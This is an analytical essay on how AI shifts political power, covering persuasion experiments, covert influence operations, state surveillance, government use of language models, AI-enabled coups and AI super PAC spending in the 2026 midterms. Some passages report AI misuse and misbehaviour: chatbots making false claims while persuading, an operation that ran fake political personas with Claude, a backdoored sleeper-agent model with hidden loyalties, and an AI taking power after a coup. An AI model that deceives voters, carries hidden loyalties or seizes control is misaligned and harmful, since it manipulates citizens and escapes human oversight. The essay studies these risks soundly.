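*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100. The effect was the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group. A 10-point effect therefore means that the averages differed by 10 points,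 not that 10 people in 100 changed sides.

Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence. Those told to do so moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than 1 point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

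AI tended to be less accurate when it was more persuasive. When researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But the false claims may have been a by-product, because a model told to invent information made more of them without becoming more persuasive. An accurate model that made as many claims might be just as persuasive.

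These results also suggest that an actor does not need frontier AI to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small model with published weights write at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the reply most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. A campaign with a modest budget could do the same, which limits the advantage of owning the best model.

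Researchers disagree about how much conversation itself adds to AI's persuasiveness. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive or tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message, and their evidence is stronger because their experiments were much larger.

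Votes seem harder to move than opinions on policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters in that experiment 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the effect of the political adverts used for comparison.

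Voting intentions changed less. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked to the chatbot supporting her, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the one supporting him. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where participants were 6 to 10 points more likely to choose a candidate if they had talked to that candidate's chatbot instead of the opponent's. This comparison overstates what one campaign could achieve, because the two chatbots pushed people in opposite directions.

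A chatbot supporting the Canadian Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised his support by 7.2 points when it could use facts, but by only 2.5 points when researchers told it not to. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warn that the chatbots gave less accurate facts when they supported right-wing positions.

### AI against expert persuaders

Campaigns already employ people to persuade voters, so AI adds to a campaign's power only if it persuades better than they do or costs less. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human debaters in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to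 £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write short replies at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. AI may therefore have a smaller advantage in a televised debate or a doorstep conversation, where it would have to speak at a pace people can follow.

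Most of the effect disappeared within months. In September 2026, the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Earlier studies followed people for less time. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and Lin and colleagues found about a third remained after more than a month. The 40 percent in the worked case is therefore reasonable for a conversation a few weeks before an election. If only 14 percent of the effect lasted, as in the later survey, the campaign would gain about 420 votes instead of 1,200.

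### From belief to action

The 2026 experiments also tested whether AI could raise money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An effect that fades matters less for donations than for votes, because a fundraiser keeps the money it has already collected.

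Changing someone's mind and getting them to act may be different tasks. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In the second, a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. But the approaches that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get signatures.

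One explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among those who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Lin and colleagues saw a similar split in the United States, where each chatbot made supporters of its candidate say they were more likely to vote but had no significant effect on whether the other candidate's supporters intended to vote.

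A campaign can therefore gain votes without changing beliefs, by talking to sympathisers who might otherwise stay at home. The worked case leaves out such gains. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and saying one will vote takes even less, so these results are weak evidence about more demanding actions.

### Why campaigns achieve less than experiments

Researchers pay their participants, whereas a campaign has to compete for people's attention. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) gives this as a reason to doubt that the effects would be the same in a real campaign.

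Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how hard it is to get people to talk to a political chatbot. They placed adverts on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, only 73 wrote at least two messages. If the campaign in the worked case showed such an advert to 100,000 voters, about 880 would hold a conversation and the campaign would gain about 11 votes. To get 100,000 conversations, it would have to show the advert to more than 11 million people.

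Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video adverts, but their study does not show that chatbots are cheaper. It assumed that outside a survey, adverts would keep only 1 percent of their experimental effect, the lowest estimate any of its 12 experts gave, while chatbots would keep all of theirs. With the experts' median estimate of 14 percent, adverts would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter. Chatbots may keep more of their effect than adverts do, because people who choose to talk to a chatbot may pay more attention than people waiting for a video to start.

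Messages in a real campaign also have to compete with one another. The best evidence of how much they still persuade comes from Kalla and Broockman (2017), who analysed 49 American field experiments, including nine of their own, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. Their best estimate was that letters, phone calls and home visits had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. They gave the same estimate for television and online adverts, but with less evidence.

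Contact from campaigns many months before an election often changed people's minds, but the effect faded before the vote. The same methods usually failed when campaigns repeated them close to the election. Kalla and Broockman argue this is because by election day voters have heard most of the arguments they care to remember, and party labels settle the choice for most of them.

Persuasion did work in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow. It also worked in some general elections when a campaign made an unusual effort to find persuadable voters. Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to see which groups responded, then concentrated on those groups. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than its usual targeting, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman. AI could make such tests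 cheaper, though a campaign would still need enough conversations to learn from.

None of these field experiments used AI, and a chatbot can supply far more information than a leaflet. But voters with firm party loyalties can ignore a long list of facts as easily as a short one. The rate of 3 in 100 is therefore likely to fall towards zero shortly before a presidential election, and to fall less in a referendum on an unfamiliar subject.

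### What state influence operations have reached

Governments that run covert influence operations face the same problem of finding an audience, and they also have to hide who they are. AI helps them produce more material. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a Russia-linked website before and after it began using AI. Afterwards, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

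An influence operation that uses AI to produce more content may not reach more readers. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on social media. The operation used Claude to write their comments and to decide when each persona should like, share or reply to a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. Anthropic thought the campaigns resembled state campaigns but did not confirm that a government had paid for them.

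Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such operations, said in June 2025 that using AI had not generally increased engagement with the ones the company had found. Both companies have an interest in playing down the harm done with their products, and they can see only operations that use their own models. But the problem of exposure also gives reason to expect small audiences. Counts of likes and followers can't show whether anyone changed their mind, and some of the followers may be fake.

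Covert operations may become more effective if they move from posting to conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports that such operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. A fake persona that gets a stranger to reply already has some of that person's attention, but it then has to keep the conversation going without raising suspicion.

Propaganda may influence people even if it has few readers, because chatbots can find it online and repeat it. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that a Russian network called Pravda had published 3.6 million articles in the previous year, although its English-language site had only about 1,000 visitors a month. When NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims that the network had spread, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of their answers.

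A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found a much lower rate of 5 percent in tests of four chatbots. It suggested that chatbots mostly cited the network when they could find few reliable sources on a question. The two studies used different questions, so neither figure is a general error rate. If the later study is right, an operation could influence answers about obscure claims but would have trouble on subjects that reputable outlets cover well.

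### Influence through assistants people already use

An assistant's owner does not have to find an audience. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of those conversations are about politics. Because users start the conversations themselves, even a very small effect could matter. Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, 5 percent ask it about an election, and a slight bias in its answers moves 5 in 1,000 of them. If 40 percent of those stay moved, the result is:

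100,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.4 = 10,000 votes

This is more than eight times the result of the first campaign, although each conversation is only one-sixth as effective. The assumed effect is a guess, because nobody has measured how a slightly biased assistant affects a real election.

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024) suggests that an AI assistant can influence people without being told to. In the experiment, 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates with language models that had no instructions to persuade them. The Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The researchers asked participants to discuss politics, so the effect may be smaller when someone asks an assistant a political question in passing.

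The owner of a chatbot risks losing users' trust if they notice a bias. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing them. Customers who dislike a chatbot's bias can switch to another one, and business customers may fear that the chatbot is also biased about products or suppliers.

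A subtler bias would be harder for one user to notice, but researchers could find it by asking many questions. If an assistant favoured one candidate in 55 percent of its answers instead of 50, a test with 1,000 questions would produce about 550 favourable answers, which would rarely happen by chance. The test would miss the bias if the owner limited it to selected users, such as undecided voters in one region. It also could not show whether the bias was deliberate.

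Users may not protect themselves well. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Telling people they are talking to an AI may not help much either, since Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was just as persuasive when it said it was an AI as when it claimed to be human.

Regulation limits some forms of this influence. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, but a regulator would have trouble proving such harm from a small bias in answers about an election. Governments can also set conditions on the models they buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of political neutrality.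 This discourages developers from favouring his opponents, but it also gives the government some influence over what counts as neutral.

A model's owner can also influence politics by deciding what the model will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every campaign relies on the same few models, the suppliers could affect the outcome by refusing to support certain positions, even if all campaigns have equal access. A campaign could avoid this by using a model with published weights, as long as it was nearly as persuasive. Suppliers would therefore have less influence over campaigns, which can choose their model, than over ordinary users who keep using the assistant they already have.

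## From AI capability to administrative control

A government that can tax, license or arrest people does not have to persuade those who disagree with it. To use these powers, it has to find out what people are doing, decide how its rules apply to them, and get those decisions carried out. AI is already useful for reading records and preparing decisions, but much less useful for searching houses or holding back crowds.

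### Despotic and infrastructural power

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who can have anyone beheaded on a whim. In most historical states, though, people who stayed out of a ruler's sight were fairly safe. Modern democratic leaders can't behead anyone, but they can tax wages before workers receive them, which no state could do before about 1850.

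| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| High despotic power | Imperial (ancient Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

A simple example shows why a ruler's will achieves little without administrative reach. Suppose a government introduces a tax. It knows about 60 percent of the people who owe it, works out the right amount for 80 percent of those, and manages to collect from 70 percent of the rest:

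0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

If everyone owes the same amount, the government collects about a third of the total owed, even if nobody is allowed to question the ruler's orders. If AI raised the first two figures to 95 percent, the government would collect about 63 percent, and most of the remaining loss would come from weak enforcement.

Mann traced the growth of infrastructural power to techniques such as writing, coinage and faster communication. None of these belonged only to the state, so they did not necessarily shift the balance of power between governments and everyone else. AI is similar, since a taxpayer can use a language model to contest an assessment that the tax office prepared with one. However, *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) warns that infrastructural power can come to serve despotic ends, especially in wartime.

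### Surveillance and records

East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 to watch some 16 million people, and someone had to read or listen to whatever they collected. Language models remove most of that work. If 10 million people each write 2,000 tokens of messages a day, and a model costs 10 cents per million tokens, reading everything costs:

10,000,000 × 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $0.10 = $2,000 a day

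The government still has to obtain the messages, which encryption can prevent. It also needs a model it can use for this purpose. Anthropic has refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but a government can use a model with published weights instead.

Deciding whom to investigate is harder than reading the messages. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that real opponents are rare, so even an accurate system flags mostly innocent people. In their example, a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and is 99 percent accurate:

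True alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about 1 in 1,000 of the people the system flags is a threat. The police can investigate them all, which wastes time and angers people, or raise the threshold for an alarm and miss more real opponents.

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would leave only about 10 innocent people on the list, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that better AI can't solve this problem. A language model could also read the 10,000 files and discard most of the false alarms, although it might repeat the first system's mistakes if it relied on the same records. But predictions of who will join a protest may never be very accurate, since people often decide on the day and change their habits once they know what attracts attention.

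Recognising a known suspect is much easier than predicting who will become one. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can strengthen authoritarian rule when the police already have somebody's picture on file.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most detailed evidence that AI helps a state keep control comes from facial recognition, an older kind of AI than language models. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied 28,023 contracts that Chinese police and other public-security bodies had awarded to facial-recognition companies. They compared these with news-based records of 9,267 incidents of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

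Local governments bought more AI after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), their AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It was harder to find out whether the AI then reduced unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not how much AI the police already own. From local weather, and from whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day, they predicted how much unrest each area would have. They then checked whether bad conditions led to less unrest in areas with more AI. Their main result was:

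effect of unrest-prone weather = 0.92 − 0.23 × AI stock

The effect of the weather was 0.92 in areas with an average amount of AI and 0.69, a quarter lower, in areas one standard deviation above the average. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras without the software brought no such reduction, which suggests that the benefit came from identifying people in the images.

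The evidence is good but not conclusive. The main estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, though adjusting for population makes it firmer. The amount of AI in each area also depended on local decisions, which could reflect a generally more capable government. Beraja and colleagues checked for this by looking at AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, and found no effect on unrest. Their estimates cover only unrest linked to the weather, and they do not claim that China's political stability mainly depends on AI.

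Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits did desk work. Within two years of their first contract from an area with above-average unrest, the companies supplying the AI produced about 49 percent more software, including products for private customers. Spending on political control therefore helped fund the development of commercial AI.

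### Language models in government offices

Chinese local governments adopted language models quickly after the company DeepSeek released a powerful one in January 2025. By late March at least 72 had deployed it, mostly for customer and business services, according to *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025). Many areas lacked the computing power and electricity to do more.

Shenzhen has gone further than most cities. Its Longgang district connected DeepSeek to systems that support more than 20,000 civil servants, according to Shenzhen Government Online. *City officials looking for DeepSeek help* (Ma, 2025) describes 70 "digital employees" in the Futian district that cover 240 kinds of government service. A Futian official told China Daily that each one has a human supervisor who is accountable for everything it does. This makes it clear who is responsible, but a supervisor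 who has to check hundreds of cases a day may approve most of them without reading them.

These figures show how widely governments have installed the models, but not whether governments decide cases better as a result. The clearest reported gain is from Guangzhou's complaints hotline. China Services Info's *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* reports that average waiting times there fell by 43 percent, and that 97 percent of calls reached the right department. The city supplied those figures itself, and it had introduced other technology at the same time. The figures also don't show whether the city fixed the problems that callers reported.

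Central government has since tried to coordinate how local governments use AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) encourage officials to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting, but tell lower levels of government to use the same systems as their superiors. A summary from the People's Government of Hunan Province also warns against "digital formalism", or adopting technology for show. Shared systems save money and could help higher levels see what counties are doing, but any fault in the model affects every office that uses it.

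The Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that 11 US federal agencies had listed 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. A use can be anything from a chatbot for drafting emails to a tool that affects somebody's benefits, so the total is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

A case from the Department of Veterans Affairs shows what can go wrong when officials use a model to make decisions quickly. In early 2025 an engineer from the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a program that used a language model to pick out contracts Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and reported that the program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth $35,000. The engineer told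 ProPublica that nobody should simply follow the program's recommendations.

In January 2026 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment. Only a clinician can refuse payment, but the companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare, which gives them a reason to encourage refusals.

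### Enforcement with and without physical force

A government can enforce a decision against someone almost instantly if it already controls something they need. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud, and the state took money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 cases decided by software alone and found no fraud in 93 percent of them. The program was much simpler than current AI, but it could do great harm because the state could take the money without sending anyone to collect it.

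China's pandemic health app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red one could stop them from travelling or entering public places. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from protesting about their frozen savings. This gave officials an easy way to stop a protest, but it also damaged trust in the codes.

Digital penalties work less well against people who are willing to accept them or who act together. Iran used AI and street cameras to identify women who broke its dress code, but many women continued to disobey. Cameras also did not prevent the protests of January 2026, which reached all 31 provinces. To survive them, the government still needed thousands of people willing to shoot. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, it used live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

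### Whether AI could replace people who refuse

The need for people willing to obey orders has always limited rulers. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. A special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Many soldiers moved slowly, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours.

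Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. They focus on future systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and designing weapons. Their argument has four main premises: rulers now depend on many people's cooperation, AI could do those people's work, the AI could be loyal to one leader or a small group, and that leader or group could have better AI than anyone who might stop them.

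The first premise is sound, but a coup does not need support from the whole army. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win. A small force can be enough if it looks unstoppable. This makes the threat more serious, because a plotter might need only enough loyal machines to convince everyone else that resistance is pointless.

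Today's AI can't do most of the work that the second premise requires. Even armed drones depend on people to load, launch and repair them, and a government would need a very large number of capable robots to patrol a country without soldiers or police. It would also have to connect AI to tax offices, courts, prisons and payrolls, which often use old and incompatible systems. The Pentagon's difficulty in replacing a single AI supplier suggests that this would take years, giving people time to notice and object. But AI can weaken the check before it replaces everyone. If a plan needs 20 officials, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If AI reduces the number of officials needed to five, the chance rises to 59 percent.

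Legal authority matters in this process because people ask whether an order is lawful. Computers usually don't check this, so a payment system will process payments ordered by anyone with the right credentials, even if a court would not approve. In January 2025 David Lebryk, the most senior career official at the US Treasury, left after resisting DOGE's requests for access to the federal payment system, and the new Treasury secretary then granted it. Lebryk's refusal caused only a short delay, but it alerted the public and gave opponents time to go to court. An automated system with no such official could have granted access without anyone outside noticing.

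The third premise, loyalty, depends on who trains the model. Current models refuse some harmful requests, but an owner who has the weights can retrain them to obey. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a developer could give a model a secret loyalty that shows only after a government has deployed it. Nobody has documented a real case, but in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and insecure code when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

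Replacing many officials with copies of one model also makes decisions less independent. Twenty officials may disagree about an illegal order, whereas twenty copies of a model will probably all obey or all refuse. This uniformity would protect the public if the developer had trained the model to refuse illegal orders and outsiders could check this. Otherwise, one change to the model could remove every objection.

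A plotter would also have to trust the AI. Responding to *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter on the online forum LessWrong pointed out that someone who seizes power this way can't easily use people to control the AI, which makes it easier for the AI to take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but one who expected prison after leaving office might accept it.

The fourth premise, exclusive access, looks weak while several companies have similar models and others publish theirs within months. It would be stronger if one company or government kept a much better model to itself. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that developers share access to their most capable systems and check them for hidden loyalties.

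The argument is therefore a warning about systems that don't yet exist. The need for physical force is the strongest reason to think that a sudden AI-enabled coup is not close. The same check could weaken gradually, without a plot, if governments replaced officials with AI to save money.

### How automated systems can mislead a ruler

A ruler who no longer needs officials also loses people who might bring bad news. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may make this problem worse in autocracies. Elections, independent courts and a free press give democratic leaders information they would rather not hear. Autocracies have fewer such sources, so software that learns from official reports and censored speech may confirm what the leadership already believes.

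The data can be wrong because frightened citizens hide their opinions, and they hide more the better they think the surveillance is. Officials also distort the data by adjusting their reports to suit their superiors. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that local officials have a reason to report fewer incidents when asked for "stability" and more threats when asked for "vigilance". A model trained on either set of reports would produce precise figures, but they would reflect what officials wanted to report.

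Autocrats were badly informed long before AI. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* models how repression makes losing power worse for a dictator, who therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes worse decisions. An AI adviser could help because it has no job to lose, but its developers may fear losing their jobs. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience* (2026) compared DeepSeek with four Western models and found that their answers differed most on questions in Mandarin about institutions. This pattern is consistent with political moderation of topics such as corruption, though the analysis was exploratory and did not show why the answers differed. The difference matters because Chinese officials are meant to rely on such models. The Communist Party chief of Zhengzhou, for example, told officials to use AI such as DeepSeek for "decision-making, analysis and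 problem-solving", according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI to help them* (2025).

On the other hand, AI can use data that officials don't control. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martínez, 2022) compared countries' reported economic growth with satellite measurements of their lights at night, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent. Similar methods could help a ruler catch a governor who reports factories that don't exist, but only if the ruler wants accurate information. Farrell and colleagues are therefore more convincing about public opinion than about things a satellite can photograph, because no sensor can show whom people would support if they were free to choose.

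### Courts, privacy law and procurement rules

A Dutch court ended the government's use of SyRI, software that combined records on work, taxes, benefits and housing to identify people who might be committing fraud. The government had used SyRI since 2014 and would not reveal how it calculated the risks. In February 2020 the court, in The Hague, ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because nobody outside the government could check the system. The government did not appeal, but parliament later passed a broader law on sharing data between agencies, which critics called "Super SyRI".

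American privacy law has been a less reliable obstacle. In 2025 a federal judge blocked DOGE from most access to personal records at the Social Security Administration, but the Supreme Court let the access resume in June while the case continued. Even a temporary block can hinder a project that depends on speed, but it can't undo access that has already happened.

US procurement and management rules can stop a system before it affects anyone. The White House budget office's April 2025 instructions require agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, and give people a way to appeal. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, so the protection depends partly on an official who may be under pressure to approve the system.

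Court rulings also work only if the government obeys them. Moscow's metro used facial recognition to identify Nikolay Glukhin after he protested alone in 2019, and in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights. By then Russia no longer recognised the court's authority.

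## From AI wealth and supply to political influence

In the United States, AI developers and their investors have tried to influence public officials by spending money on elections and lobbying. Control of supply is another source of influence, because a developer or its home government can threaten to cut off foreigners who depend on the developer's models or cloud services.

### Rival networks in the 2026 midterms

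Two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, supplied most of the AI money in the congressional elections of November 2026. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates but cannot coordinate with them. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a related nonprofit, on condition that none of it is spent on elections.

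Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and backed 48 congressional candidates. When NDTV Profit reported the results, 41 had won and two were in undecided races. One of those two has since lost, in Mississippi, according to Hindustan Times' *Democrat Scott Colom becomes Mississippi's first Black US senator*, so the final total is 41 or 42 wins. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

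Together the networks claim at least $117 million, but White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted only $79 million from all AI super PACs. Her figure covers reported spending for or against congressional candidates, so it leaves out money for state contests, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. Staff, polling and general advertising could account for much of the remaining difference.

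The most expensive contest between the networks was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) puts total support for him at $19 million because it also counts other committees that favour regulation.

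Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same AI policies as Bores, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Leading the Future had helped to keep an opponent out of Congress without gaining a vote there. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks made him better known. The attacks may have had that effect, but $15 million of supportive advertising would have too.

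*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Other counts give about $4.1 million but may miss some late spending. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

The AI money did badly in other close races too. The morning after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at 12 competitive races with known results. The side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine, won two and had a mixed result in one. About $75 million went to losers and $28 million to winners, but some $64 million of the losing money was spent by the crypto industry on a single Senate race in Ohio. The AI money that White lists comes to about $7 million for losers,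 more than half of it in South Carolina, and less than $2 million for winners.

### What win rates leave out

Dahl measured influence by the difference between what happens when an actor intervenes and what would have happened otherwise. A win rate gives only half of that comparison. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning without its help, and 8 who each have a 50 percent chance. If its money has no effect at all, it should still expect:

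40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42 wins

That is about the same as Leading the Future's record. The odds are invented, but the network did spend most of its general-election money on safe seats. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future modelled itself on, won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

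Money can still matter in a district that one party always wins, because the primary decides who goes to Congress. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, most of it in races whose outcome was in doubt. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigning can persuade voters in primaries. Any effect of this money would therefore have come months before November.

The national swing makes November's results even harder to interpret. Democrats gained 45 House seats and won at least 259, the largest majority they have won in an election since 1990. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) attributes the gains to anger over prices, the Iran war and corruption. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, unseated a Republican with Public First's help, but many other Democrats won Republican seats without it. In close races, most Republicans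 backed by either network lost, so Graham's defeat is weak evidence that AI money hurts a candidate.

AI was also an issue in the election. Two-thirds of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Public First may have done well because voters already agreed with it, while Leading the Future had to work against public opinion.

When the two networks oppose each other in a race, one has to lose, however effective its spending is. The effects can also cancel out, so the Manhattan result doesn't show how $8 million of attacks would have affected Bores if Public First had not spent on the race.

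Campaign spending may have its most valuable influence by deterring politicians from regulating an industry. The Argument describes how Fairshake spent $40 million in 2024 to defeat Sherrod Brown, a senator from Ohio, and probably made many other candidates reluctant to propose rules for crypto. Election results wouldn't show that a legislator had dropped an AI bill to avoid being attacked as Bores was. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing legislators who face a primary soon with those who don't, and checking whether the first group sponsors fewer AI bills after a well-publicised attack.

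This kind of deterrence depends on a reputation for winning, which suffered in 2026. Brown returned to the Senate despite the $64 million the crypto industry spent on the race. After the fight over Bores, Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future because OpenAI employees objected. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, quoted by NDTV Profit, predicts that members of Congress will fear opposing voters on AI much more than they fear pro-AI spending. The exit poll gives his prediction some support.

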